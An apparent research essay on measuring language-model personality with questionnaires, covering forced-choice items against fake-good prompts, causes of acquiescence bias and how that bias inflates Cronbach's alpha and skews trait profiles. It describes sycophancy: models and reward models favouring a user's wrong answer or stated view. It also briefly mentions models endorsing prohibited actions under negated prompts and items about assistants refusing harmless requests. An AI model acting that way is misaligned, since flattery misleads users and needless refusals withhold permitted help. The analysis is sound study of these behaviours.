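Any forced-choice pair cancels out agreement bias, but it cancels out social desirability bias only if the two statements are equally desirable. A preference for the left or right side would remain, so Okada and colleagues randomized which statement appeared on each side.

With separate ratings, the fake-good instruction shifted scores in a flattering direction on all five traits in all nine models, and all 45 effects were significant at the 1% level. With the matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 were significant, and most of the models' overall shifts were in the ranges that Okada and colleagues call negligible (up to 0.2) or moderate (up to 0.5).

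The drop from 45 significant effects to 4 overstates the improvement. With 50 personas and a strict correction for multiple comparisons, an effect has to reach roughly 0.5 to be significant, so many of the other 41 could still be moderate. Some models kept a noticeable shift, and larger models weren't consistently better than smaller ones.

A model that follows an instruction to present itself in the best light is doing what the user asked. The experiment shows that separate ratings are easy to fake and matched pairs much harder, but it doesn't measure how much a model flatters itself without being told to. If the honest answers were already inflated, subtracting them to calculate the shift would hide that inflation. Okada and colleagues describe the fake-good condition as a stress test, which seems right.

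### What desirability matching gives up

The forced-choice scores were usually less accurate than scores from separate ratings. Okada and colleagues measured accuracy by correlating each model's estimated trait scores under honest instructions with the levels written into the personas. Most of the forced-choice correlations were still at least .50, which they consider acceptable. Part of the loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60.

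Another part probably comes from the matching. Someone who is both respectful and calm would choose the middle of the scale for "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", and so would someone who is neither. All 30 pairs match two statements from the desirable ends of their traits or two from the undesirable ends. The pairs can show which of two traits is stronger in a person, but they provide little information about whether the person is admirable in general, except where one statement reflects its trait more strongly than the other.

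The fake-good instruction shifts all five traits in the desirable direction together, and these pairs are worst at measuring that kind of change. The format itself therefore accounts for some of the reduction in bias. It also accounts for some of the lost accuracy, because Okada and colleagues gave the personas realistic correlations between traits, and people with one desirable trait tend to have others. If every statement reflected its trait equally strongly and the pairs captured only differences between traits, even perfect answers would produce scores that correlated only about .74 with the personas' trait levels.

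Saucier and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in people. Each Big Five trait combines a description with a judgment of good or bad, and the general judgment helps predict behavior. Removing it loses real information along with the flattery. Okada and colleagues therefore prefer separate ratings when the aim is to recover a persona under honest conditions, and forced choice between matched pairs when a model has a reason to look good.

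## Proposed causes of agreement with both versions

Socially desirable responding cannot explain why a model agrees with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", because only the second statement is flattering. Researchers have suggested other causes: training that rewards agreement, misread negations, a preference for certain answer tokens, items that don't apply to a language model, and training data that cover some tests better than others. Meyer and colleagues found that some models lean towards high numbers and others towards low ones, that each model leans much the same way throughout a personality inventory, and that larger models lean only slightly less. Any proposed cause has to fit these findings.

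### Training that rewards agreement

Post-training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Sühr and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have caused the agree bias in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. If people prefer responses that agree with them, an assistant may learn to agree with whatever it reads, including both an item and its opposite.

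Reward models tend to favor agreement with users. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they favored the user's wrong answer on 22% to 55% of the questions they had otherwise judged correctly.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training turns such a preference into behavior. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. In the simplest case, every response that agrees earns $\Delta$ more reward than every response that doesn't. Training then changes the probability of agreeing from $p$ to

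$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta\Delta}}{p\,e^{\beta\Delta} + 1 - p}$$

where $\beta$ is how strongly the training favors high-reward responses. Suppose $e^{\beta\Delta}$ is 3. A model that would have agreed half the time now agrees 75% of the time, but one that would have agreed 2% of the time rises only to about 6%. The training therefore matters most where the model had no settled answer. If a model was undecided about both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", it could end up agreeing with both.

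That conclusion holds only if the reward model favors agreement with questionnaire items, and the evidence concerns agreement with users. Shapira and colleagues stress that the bias is a preference for the view a user has signaled, as in "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". A researcher who puts "I worry about things" in a prompt isn't claiming that the model worries. The model might still treat the item as an assertion to go along with, as deferential people do in the sociologists' account of acquiescence. But even when users stated a false belief, public reward models scored agreeing responses higher on average for only 30% to 40% of prompts. On the remaining prompts, selecting the highest-scoring responses made the model less sycophantic.

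Meyer and colleagues object that a learned habit of agreeing should push every model in the same direction, whereas some of their models lean towards high numbers and others towards low ones. Rewarded agreement therefore can't be the only cause, but it could still contribute. A model might lean strongly towards low numbers after pretraining, and post-training might weaken that lean without reversing it. Their study can't be used to check this because it includes only post-trained models. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares matched base and post-trained models, but a difference in their questionnaire scores could come from a change in either the trait or the bias.

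The effects of model size also make it harder to attribute this agreement to sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies in which sycophancy increased with model size, but the response bias in personality ratings decreases slightly in larger models.

### Does agreeing with users go with agreeing with items?

If the same habit produces both behaviors, models that give way to users should also say yes to opposite statements. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, comes closest to testing this, with 106 models and 20 everyday decisions between two reasonable options. For example, one prompt asks whether Luna is a better name for a new cat than Willow, and another asks whether Willow is better than Luna. A model that says yes to both has contradicted itself, so the share of yes answers across both options works much like an agree bias index. Parikh then changed the question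 to "Luna is the better choice, right?" and measured the change in the share of yes answers.

Across models, the share of yes answers to the neutral question was nearly unrelated to the effect of adding "right?", with correlations between −.2 and .2 in each of three wordings. Claude Sonnet 5 said yes to 79% of the neutral questions that named both options, so it must often have called both of them the better choice. Adding "right?" lowered that share by 26 points. Phi-4 said yes to 1% of the same neutral questions, and adding "right?" raised its share by 11 points.

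A general tendency to say yes can persist when a user expresses a view. The effect of "right?" is the difference between the shares of yes answers to that wording and to the neutral question, so a correlation near zero means that models with more yes answers to the neutral question also gave more yes answers to "right?", by about the same amount. Only the user's additional influence seems to be separate from the general tendency. The test also involved decisions instead of self-descriptions, and a model already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move in one direction.

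Sycophancy depends on the user's wording. Adding "right?" raised agreement by 7 points for Claude 3 Haiku but lowered it by 39 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and most of the other model families that Parikh followed over time also moved from agreement towards resistance. Yet when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 points across all models.

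Newer models resist users, which weakens the objection that sycophancy training would push every model the same way. Some developers may have trained so hard against sycophancy that their models now lean towards disagreement. If so, the models that resist users most should also say no to neutral questions most often, but the correlation between the two is near zero.

Post-training makes models more agreeable towards users. Parikh compared base and final versions from four open training pipelines, and the effect of "I've settled on Luna" grew in all of them, including from 2 to 24 points in Tulu 3 8B and from 19 to 36 in OLMo 3.1 32B. But the tendency may start before post-training. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, in Llama-3.1-8B. The base model already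 had heads that carry a stated wrong answer into the model's response. Post-training raised the average effect of the ten strongest from 0.051 to 0.116 and barely changed the heads that retrieve the correct answer.

In the base-model test, the wrong answer was a statement not attributed to any user. Questionnaire items are also unattributed statements, so base models might lean towards agreeing with them even before training on human feedback. This is a conjecture, because these heads may respond differently to a statement that the model has to rate.

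### Misread negations

Suppose a model has a trait level of $\theta$ on a scale from 1 to 5 and no preference for either end, but overlooks "not" in some statements and so reads a fraction $q$ of the reverse-coded items as if they were forward-keyed. Its average raw answers are then

$$\bar{F} = \theta, \qquad \bar{R} = (1-q)(6-\theta) + q\theta$$

and the usual estimate of its bias is $\hat{b} = q(\theta - 3)$. If the model has an agreeableness of 4 and a neuroticism of 2, and misreads half of the reverse-coded items, it will seem to have a bias of +0.5 on agreeableness and −0.5 on neuroticism. This doesn't match the data, where a model tends to lean the same way on every trait.

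Misreading also does not easily explain the positive correlations between forward-keyed and reverse-coded averages. When $\theta$ rises by one point, $\bar{R}$ changes by $2q - 1$ points. If models differ only in the trait and all misread the same fraction of items, the correlation is positive only when they misread more than half of all reverse-coded items, counting those without negation.

The correlations also barely changed when Meyer and colleagues left out the negated items. As a second check, they used the Barratt scale, a measure of impulsivity in which only 1 of 30 items has an explicit negation, and the models' answers followed the same pattern as on the other instruments.

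Language models still have trouble with negation. In the July 2026 benchmark from Hasan and colleagues, 29 models averaged 68% to 71% accuracy on each of five affirmative ways of asking whether a conclusion holds. Average accuracy fell to between 49% and 58% on four of the negated versions, such as "Is it false that...?", and to 29% on "Does it not follow that...?". Some of the most accurate models, including Claude Opus 4.7, had the largest drops on that last wording. The same paper cites an audit of ethical decisions in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under a simple negation and 100% of the time under a compound one.

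But the models' preference for one answer didn't depend on negation. Hasan and colleagues scored each model by its accuracy on yes-questions or on no-questions, whichever was lower, so a strong preference for either word leads to a low score. Scores based only on affirmative questions correlated at .90 with scores based on all questions. Qwen3-0.6B accepted 97% of invalid conclusions when the question contained no negation. So misreading "not" can add to a model's contradictions on badly worded items, but it can't be the main source of the bias.

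### Tokens that are likely whatever the item says

A model starts with a prior, meaning that some answers are more probable than others before the item's content has any effect. For example, the digit 4 may be probable simply because it often follows a rating scale. The item's content then shifts these probabilities, but it changes the final answer only if its effect is strong enough to outweigh the prior.

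In the following example, a model's prior favors 4. Each row multiplies the prior by the evidence from an item and rescales the results to add up to 1, apart from rounding. The weak evidence for disagreement multiplies the five probabilities by 1.5, 1.25, 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and the weak evidence for agreement uses the same multipliers in reverse order. The strong evidence uses multipliers of 8, 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.125.

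| Evidence from the item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .10 | .15 | .20 | .40 | .15 | 4 |
| Weak, for disagreement | .16 | .20 | .21 | .34 | .09 | 4 |
| Weak, for agreement | .05 | .11 | .18 | .45 | .20 | 4 |
| Strong, for disagreement | .47 | .35 | .12 | .06 | .01 | 1 |

With weak evidence, the model answers 4 to both an item and its opposite, even though the content affects its probabilities. Recording only the most probable answer gives a bias of 1 point and a trait score of exactly 3. Averaging over the probabilities gives mean answers of 3.64 and 3.01, so the bias is about 0.33 and the trait score is about 3.3. Always taking the most probable answer can therefore exaggerate a mild preference for agreeing and hide a weak trait. This doesn't fully explain agreement with both versions, because Meyer and colleagues found the same general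 pattern when they read the probabilities of the open-weight models.

Priors of this kind are well documented. Hasan and colleagues trace the research to a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues, who estimated a model's prior by giving it an input with no content. Correcting for this prior greatly improved accuracy on classification tasks. The benchmark results suggest that current models still have strong priors over "yes" and "no".

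Unlike rewarded agreement, a token prior can easily favor high numbers in one model and low numbers in another. If a token prior causes the bias, changing the answer labels should also change the bias. When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and alternated what the letters meant, some apparent deference to users nearly vanished. When the question named only the tested option, the effect of "right?" fell from 24 to 6 points in Phi-4 and from 16 to 0 in Qwen-2.5-72B. Much of the apparent agreement with users in these older models was a bias toward answering "yes".

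Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was most consistent within an inventory and less consistent between questionnaires and behavioral tasks, which use different answer labels. This pattern also fits a preference for certain labels. But a tendency to agree could produce the same pattern, because a behavioral task such as choosing between two lotteries contains no statement to agree with.

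### Items that do not apply

A prior determines the answer only if the item provides little evidence, and many items may provide a language model with almost none. For example, "I like to go to parties" presupposes a body and a social life, and Meyer and colleagues suggest that such items may lack validity for language models. If nothing in the model favors agreeing or disagreeing with this item or its opposite, even a small preference for one end of the scale will determine both answers.

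A model may also reject both versions of an item because neither applies to it. For example, a model that attributes no feelings to itself may disagree with both "I often feel sad" and "I often feel cheerful", which counts as nay-saying in the bias estimate. A model that answers like a person might agree with one of them. Some of the apparent bias could therefore come from differences in how models describe themselves.

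Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found evidence of such differences. They gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that the single dimension that best captured how the models' scores differed accounted for 47.1% of the variance. Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated 289 of the items. Items that described more inner life tended to correlate more positively with the dimension (r = .23), and more socially desirable items tended to correlate more negatively (r = −.39).

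In another condition, Plisiecki and colleagues told the models to answer as a typical human. The models disagreed with one another less, and items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy were among those where disagreement fell most. Unusable answers also fell, from 7.1% to 3.1%. Both results would fit with models having trouble applying such items to themselves. However, asking for a typical human's answers also encourages conventional ones, which could reduce disagreement on its own.

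The dimension is not simply a response bias. A tendency to choose high numbers should make nearly all items correlate with the dimension in the same direction, but items about emotional overwhelm correlated positively and items about loneliness negatively. The six properties that the students rated, including inner-life content and desirability, together explained only 22.1% of the variation between items. If a refusal to claim feelings were the main cause of double rejection, the bias should be concentrated on emotional items, but it appears in the personality data on all five traits, including conscientiousness.

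Items that do apply to language models give a more direct test. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 240 rating items about things assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. About half were reverse-coded. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. In the 100 items that Contreras kept, the gap between forward-keyed and reverse-coded items was at most 0.22 points on any scale, compared with a gap of 0.60 in the personality data, where the average bias was 0.30 points.

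The comparison favors the inapplicability explanation, but only weakly. Contreras kept the items whose answers fitted a common dimension, which tends to remove items where a lean toward agreeing or disagreeing outweighs the content. Two of the five scales kept few reverse-coded items. If the reported gaps are averages over models, opposite leans would also cancel out. It would be better to compare each model's bias on the two questionnaires, since the same 25 models also answered the 44-item Big Five Inventory on the same five-point scale.

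### Familiar and unfamiliar tests

The models' average absolute bias was 0.30 on the personality scales and 0.51 on the risk instruments. Meyer and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more about personality tests, and how people answer them, than about measures of risk-taking. A model trained on many texts about extraversion questionnaires would have learned which answers go together, even if the items didn't describe the model. It would have learned less about the answers to a less familiar instrument, so its prior would matter more there.

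The gap has other possible explanations. The risk instruments include lottery tasks with two options, where a slight preference for B can produce B every time if the researcher always records the most probable choice. On a five-point scale, a slight preference for high numbers may only turn a 3 into a 4. The risk items also concern different behavior, which may apply to a language model even less. Without an estimate of how often each test appears in the training data, the difference between 0.30 and 0.51 is only suggestive.

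The Contreras questionnaire is a problem for this account because its items were newly written and the gaps between the two kinds of item were still small. Familiarity with a test therefore doesn't seem necessary for fairly consistent answers, although this evidence is also weak because of how the items were selected.

Language models might also learn acquiescence from their training data. Braun thought it reasonable to expect this bias because models learn from text written by people, who tend to agree. But imitation should make most models mildly inclined to agree, so it doesn't explain why many are inclined to disagree.

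### Which causes can act together

The explanations make different predictions, some more definite than others. The last column of the table compares base models with their post-trained versions.

| Explanation | Direction of bias | Dependence on wording | Effect of model size | Base versus post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded agreement | Towards agreement | Follows the meaning of the answer, and grows when a user signals a view | More bias in larger models, if it behaves like sycophancy | More agreement after post-training |
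| Misread negation | Positive on traits above the midpoint, negative on traits below it | Appears only on negated items | Less bias if larger models read negations better | Less bias after post-training, if it improves reading |
| Token prior | Either, depending on the model | Follows the answer labels | Less bias if larger models get stronger evidence from the item | Present in both, perhaps in different directions |
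| Inapplicable items | Either, or towards rejection if the model denies having feelings | Strongest on items about bodies and feelings | Little change | More bias after post-training, if base models answer as human writers |
| Unfamiliar tests | Either | Strongest on new or obscure items | Less bias in larger models, which remember more | Present in both |

Token priors fit the two-sided bias best, and they are compatible with the explanations based on inapplicable items or unfamiliar tests. Those explain why an item provides weak evidence, and the prior explains which answer the model then gives. Misread negations can weaken the evidence further on some reverse-coded items. Human feedback may then shift the outcome towards agreement, and by the formula from Shapira and colleagues, the shift would be largest on items where the model was undecided. Rewarded agreement and token priors do make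 conflicting predictions, because a bias from rewarded agreement should follow the answer's meaning, while a bias from token priors should follow its label.

An experiment could separate these causes by giving the same questionnaires to a model at every stage of its training, starting with the base model. It would need four sets of items: published personality items, new items with the same content, new items about the behavior of assistants, and items with no meaning. The questionnaires that Plisiecki and colleagues used include an eight-item scale, called Gavagai, that can serve as the last set. Each meaningful set would contain opposites written with and without negation, and the researchers would reverse the answer labels on half the items.

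If the bias comes from token priors, it should stay with the answer labels regardless of their meaning and be strongest on the meaningless items. If it comes from rewarded agreement, it should follow the meaning of the answers and grow during training on human preferences. A difference in bias between published and newly written personality items would suggest that familiarity contributes. A difference in bias between new personality items and new items about assistants, with the format held constant, would show how much of the bias arises because the usual questions don't apply to assistants.

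## How response bias raises reliability and changes profiles

Researchers who give a questionnaire to language models usually report a profile of trait scores and a reliability coefficient to show that the scores are worth interpreting. A preference for one end of the scale distorts both, whatever its cause. It can make answers look consistent when no trait connects them, and it can raise or lower a trait score depending on how many items are reverse-coded.

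### Internal consistency and Cronbach's alpha

If ten items all measure extraversion, respondents who score high on one should tend to score high on the others. Internal consistency is the strength of this tendency, and its simplest measure is the mean inter-item correlation. To compute it, the analyst recodes the answers to the reverse-coded items, correlates each of the 45 pairs of items across respondents, and averages the correlations.

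Cronbach's alpha, which Lee Cronbach introduced in 1951, uses the same information to estimate the reliability of the whole score. The standardized version, as *Cronbach’s Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* presents it, is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

where $k$ is the number of items and $\bar{r}$ is the mean inter-item correlation. Alpha rises with the number of items because random errors average out over a longer test. A mean correlation of only .05 gives an alpha of .34 with ten items but .76 with sixty.

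Authors disagree about what counts as a good alpha. In *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, Tavakol and Dennick (2011) report acceptable values from .70 to .95 and warn that a value above .90 may mean that some items repeat one another. They also point out that alpha describes the scores of a particular sample. A high value in people therefore does not carry over to language models. Alpha also does not show why the items correlate, so a questionnaire with a high alpha may be measuring something other than the intended trait.

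### A high alpha from bias alone

Imagine a group of models that all have the same level of a trait and differ only in how strongly they lean towards high numbers. Each answer also contains some noise. If the lean and the noise contribute equally to the variation in each answer, the raw answers to any two items correlate at .5. On a questionnaire with ten forward-keyed items, this gives

$$\alpha = \frac{10 \times 0.5}{1 + 9 \times 0.5} = 0.91$$

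By the usual standards this is an excellent result, but the trait contributed nothing to it.

Now suppose that five of the items are reverse-coded. The models ignore what the items say, so their raw answers follow the same pattern as before, but recoding flips half of them. Pairs of items that run in the same direction still correlate at .5, and there are 20 of these. The other 25 pairs run in opposite directions and now correlate at −.5. The mean inter-item correlation is therefore

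$$\bar{r} = \frac{20 \times 0.5 - 25 \times 0.5}{45} = -0.056$$

and alpha is −1.11. The table shows what happens in between.

| Reverse-coded items out of ten | Mean inter-item correlation | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .50 | .91 |
| 1 | .30 | .81 |
| 2 | .14 | .63 |
| 3 | .03 | .26 |
| 4 | −.03 | −.48 |
| 5 | −.06 | −1.11 |

Reliability is a proportion of variance and can't be negative, so a negative alpha means that the method's assumptions have failed. The average covariance between the recoded items is negative, which should not happen if they all measure one trait.

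If the models had differed only in the trait, with the same amount of noise, alpha would have been .91 in every row. Researchers using an all-forward questionnaire therefore can't distinguish a group that differs only in traits from one that differs only in bias. Even with two reverse-coded items out of ten, bias alone produces an alpha of .63, which a lenient researcher might accept.

People's answers can also look reliable when the items mean nothing. Arias, Ponce and colleagues (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, asked 548 people how accurately seven invented adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. Alpha was .89, compared with .91 for seven real adjectives about extraversion. A model with one underlying trait fitted the invented words almost perfectly, and better than it fitted the real ones. But the respondents fell into groups by how they answered,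 rather than along a continuum. About 41% mostly answered "very inaccurate", 8% mostly chose the midpoint, and the rest scattered their answers. Arias and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Maul in which the items were only numbers, with no statements, and alpha was .96.

The problem showed up with reverse-coded items in another study, in which Arias and colleagues took a balanced eight-item questionnaire about whether people can change their intelligence and replaced "intelligence" with "gavagai". Plisiecki and colleagues later gave this meaningless scale to language models. Of the 610 human participants, 77 took the word to mean intelligence, and their alpha was .97. Among the 114 who gave it no meaning, alpha was .55, and a constant lean towards one end of the scale accounted for 69% of the variance the items shared. Alpha probably stayed above zero in this group because some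 people followed the parts of the sentences they understood, such as "can't really change". One said they had tried to be consistent.

### Consistency across 29 instruments

The instruments that Meyer and colleagues gave to 56 models show the same decline. Five are the personality scales, and 24 come from a risk-taking battery that includes questionnaires and choices between gambles. Some have no reverse-coded items and others are balanced. Meyer and colleagues call the proportion of items on which the trait and the bias push the answer in opposite directions "response orthogonality". In these instruments, it is the share of reverse-coded items.

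Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-coded items correlated at −.95 with the models' mean inter-item correlation (95% confidence interval −.98 to −.90). In people the correlation was −.41 (−.68 to −.05). Squaring these correlations shows that the share accounts for about 90% of the variance in consistency between instruments when models answer, and about 17% when people do.

On instruments with few or no reverse-coded items, the models' answers correlated at .61 on average, and alpha ranged from .85 to .96. People were much less consistent on the same instruments. On balanced instruments, the models' mean correlation fell to about zero and some alphas were negative, while people's mean correlation stayed well above zero.

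The −.95 by itself does not show that the models have no traits. Let $t$ be the share of the variance in each answer that comes from the trait, $c$ the share that comes from bias, and $p$ the share of reverse-coded items. Pairs of items in the same direction correlate at $t + c$, and recoded pairs in opposite directions at $t - c$. On a long scale, the average is approximately

$$\bar{r} \approx t + c(1-2p)^2$$

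With $t = .2$ and $c = .4$ on every instrument, the mean correlation would fall from .6 on an all-forward scale to .2 on a balanced one. Differences in consistency between instruments would still depend entirely on the keying, even though a third of the systematic variation came from traits. The low correlations on the balanced instruments are therefore better evidence against large trait differences than the effect of keying is, because the formula leaves only $t$ on those instruments. Those correlations are near zero but not exactly zero, and on a 60-item personality scale even a weak trait could produce a respectable alpha, so the mean inter-item correlation is a fairer basis than alpha for comparing instruments of different lengths.

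The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because the instruments are not independent. Six of the 29 come from one risk questionnaire, DOSPERT, and the same models answered all of them. Topic is also confounded with keying, since all five personality scales are close to balanced and DOSPERT has no reverse-coded items. Models were less biased on personality than on risk, so some of the decline could come from topic rather than keying.

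Further tests make that explanation less likely. Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis under ten conditions that combined their changes to the context, recording method and option order. In some conditions, they also gave the models the answer histories of 1,507 real people and recorded the probabilities of the next answer. These histories came only from the risk battery, so these conditions did not involve the personality scales. The correlation between keying and consistency was between −.83 and −.95 in all ten conditions, and splitting the models at 7.5 billion parameters changed it by at most .09.

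Reversing the response options throughout a questionnaire could not have reduced the inflated reliability, because answers biased in the same direction correlate equally strongly whichever direction that is. The proprietary models were tested only in the main condition, so these tests provide little evidence about whether the most capable models behave the same way under other prompts.

The pattern also holds for the gambling tasks, where respondents choose between two gambles, A and B. If B is always the risky option, a respondent who merely prefers the letter B looks like a consistent gambler. If the risky option is A in some problems and B in others, a respondent who likes risk switches letters to follow it, while one who prefers B still chooses B every time. With the positions balanced in this way, the models' consistency on these tasks fell to zero or below, and the lowest alpha, −.52,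 came from one of these tasks.

The decisions-from-description task gives weaker evidence than the others. It states the payoffs and probabilities of each gamble, but the position of the risky option varies with whether the gambles involve gains or losses. A model that avoided risk with gains and sought it with losses would therefore keep choosing the same letter. The analysis would count this as a response bias, although the choices would reflect a real attitude to risk that is common in people.

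For comparison, reverse coding barely reduced consistency in the fatigue questionnaire that van Sonderen and colleagues gave to patients. The mean inter-item correlation was .46 for the fitness items, .49 for the fatigue items, and .47 for all 20. Alpha for the full questionnaire was .95. If a constant bias toward one end of the scale had been the main source of consistency, mixing the two kinds of item would have brought the mean correlation close to zero.

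### One bias, several profiles

The same arithmetic applies to trait scores. In the measurement model, a respondent with trait $\theta$ and bias $b$ averages $\theta + b$ on forward-keyed items and, after recoding, $\theta - b$ on reverse-coded ones. If a share $p$ of the items is reverse-coded, the ordinary score is

$$(1-p)(\theta + b) + p(\theta - b) = \theta + (1-2p)\,b$$

A model with a trait level of 3 and a bias of 0.8 therefore scores 3.8 on an all-forward scale, 3.0 on a balanced one and 2.2 on an all-reverse one. The table compares it with a second model that has a slightly higher trait level and a negative bias.

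| Scale | Trait 3.0, bias 0.8 | Trait 3.2, bias −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| All forward-keyed | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Balanced | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| All reverse-coded | 2.2 | 3.5 |

On the all-forward scale, the first model appears to have far more of the trait than the second, although it actually has less. Shortening a balanced questionnaire without checking which items are reverse-keyed could reverse the ranking by accident, and someone who wanted a particular ranking could choose items to produce it.

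Bias can also create differences between a single model's trait scores. On the 50-item IPIP questionnaire, three of the ten intellect items are reverse-coded, compared with eight of the ten emotional stability items. A model with a trait level of 3 on both and a bias of 0.75, the size implied by GPT-3.5's agree bias index, would score 3.30 for intellect and 2.55 for emotional stability. Its tendency to choose high numbers would make it seem both curious and rather anxious.

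A balanced scale hides response bias in another way, because a model that gives the same answer to every item scores exactly 3. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that human averages on the Big Five are also near the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one reference sample. Average scores that resemble those of people are therefore poor evidence that a model has a human-like personality.

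Meyer and colleagues measured these shifts by scoring each respondent twice, once using only the forward-keyed items and once using only the reverse-coded items. They used the 14 instruments with enough reverse-coded items: the five personality traits, three facets of impulsivity, four facets of sensation seeking, and two gambling tasks. They rescaled every score from 0 to 1. The two profiles nearly coincide for the average person but differ clearly for most models, and even Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 show substantial gaps.

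Their summary figure for each respondent, the mean absolute response bias, is 0.09 for the average person and ranges from 0.15 to 0.99 for the models. It averages 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.23 for proprietary ones. On scores from 0 to 1, the gap between the two profiles can't exceed 1, so the bias, which is half the gap, can't exceed 0.5. Because the reported values go up to 0.99, they must be either the gaps themselves or biases in the original units of each instrument.

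The models' average bias in personality ratings is 0.30, but its size depends on how that figure is read. If it is in original units, the bias is 0.30 points on the five-point scale, about the same as the Brazilian students'. If it is the gap between rescaled scores, the bias is 0.60 points, about twice the students'. The 81% to 90% bias shares are the same on either reading because they come from correlations.

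The human figure of 0.09 is again for the averaged person, so comparing it with individual models exaggerates the difference. The comparison between open-weight and proprietary models doesn't have this problem, because both figures are averages of individual models' biases.

### Measurement invariance and the BFI-2

Sühr and colleagues found in 2023 that a model's answers could have a high alpha and still have the wrong structure. Besides measuring agree bias, they gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire with 12 items per trait, half of them reverse-coded. Factor analysis, which looks for the dimensions behind a set of answers, needs respondents who differ, but the models gave nearly the same answers every time. The researchers therefore told each model to answer as 100 different people, using short descriptions such as that of a vegan who does yoga every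 day and works in marketing.

In human data, the BFI-2 items sort into five groups, one for each trait. Within each group, forward-keyed and reverse-coded items load with opposite signs, because people who agree with one kind tend to disagree with the other. None of the models reproduced the five groups. GPT-4 separated the two kinds of item to a limited extent, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did not separate them at all when each item was presented in its own conversation.

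Sühr and colleagues then tested how well a statistical model with one trait behind each set of 12 items reproduced the correlations in the data. They used several indices of fit, including the comparative fit index (CFI), for which .95 or higher is conventionally acceptable. The table gives averages over the five traits when all the items were presented in one conversation.

| Respondents | Alpha | CFI, one trait per scale |
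|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | .94 | .49 |
| GPT-3.5 | .72 | .74 |
| GPT-4 | .92 | .78 |
| People | .87 | .79 |

With each item in its own conversation, alpha was still between .70 and .90 for all three models, and the fit was worse. Llama 2 had the highest alpha in the table and the worst fit.

Llama 2's high alpha is still odd, because ordinary recoding should push alpha to about zero or below on a balanced scale where forward- and reverse-coded items don't separate, as in the ten-item example. The reverse-coded answers may not have been flipped, or the software may have chosen each item's direction from the data. In either case, a high alpha would not show that the items worked as intended.

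The table also shows that a single trait per scale fits human answers badly. Each BFI-2 scale has three facets (for extraversion, sociability, assertiveness and energy level). Allowing for them raised the human CFI to .90, but GPT-4's fell to .55. This comparison isn't fair to GPT-4, because Sühr and colleagues required the facets to be uncorrelated in the language models' data, while the standard analysis of human answers, which *The Norwegian Adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* repeats, lets them correlate. Sociable people tend to be more energetic, so forbidding such correlations would probably worsen the fit in any population with a general extraversion trait.

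The most relevant test for response bias added an acquiescence factor, which raises or lowers all of a respondent's answers together. In the Norwegian data, this increased the number of traits with an acceptable fit from three to all five. For the language models, the software never found a solution, so there were no fit indices.

This failure is hard to interpret. The human analysis fixes the acquiescence factor's loading at 1 on every item, which treats acquiescence as a constant lean and adds only one number to estimate, the variance of that lean. Sühr and colleagues let the loading vary from item to item, so they had to estimate 12 loadings from only 100 simulated respondents, and the extra factor could have absorbed the trait as well as the bias. The failure doesn't show that acquiescence was absent or that it was too strong to model.

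Sühr and colleagues concluded that the BFI-2 lacks measurement invariance between people and these models. An instrument is measurement invariant if respondents with the same trait level have the same distribution of answers, whichever population they belong to. In a simple linear model, the answer to item $i$ is

$$x_i = \nu_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\xi$ is the trait, measured so that 0 is an average level. The intercept $\nu_i$ is the expected answer at that level, $\lambda_i$ is the item's loading, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Equal loadings in both populations mean that the items reflect the trait equally strongly in each. Comparing the two populations' averages also requires equal intercepts, and the strictest form of invariance adds equal noise.

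Response bias can break measurement invariance between people and language models in two ways. If every language model answered each item 0.8 points higher because of bias, all the intercepts would rise by 0.8. A person and a language model with the same trait level might then answer 3.0 and 3.8, even with identical loadings. If the amount of bias differs between language models, answers to different items also correlate for a reason unrelated to the trait, and a factor model that includes only the trait no longer fits.

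The usual test first checks that the same trait model fits each population, then forces the loadings and intercepts to be equal across populations and checks whether the fit gets worse. Sühr and colleagues stopped after the first step because the model didn't fit the language models' answers. They based their conclusion on that poor fit and on the different loadings. The descriptions they used may have contributed to both, since knowing that someone is a vegan marketer who does yoga doesn't help much in predicting how anxious or talkative they are.

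A worked example in *Position* has a similar weakness. The item about being inventive loaded .60 on openness in people but only .25 in GPT-4, so openness explained 36% of the variance in people's answers and 6% in GPT-4's. The GPT-4 data came from 100 runs of one model without personas, and 18 of the 60 items never varied. The small differences between one person's 100 attempts at a test probably wouldn't form five personality traits either.

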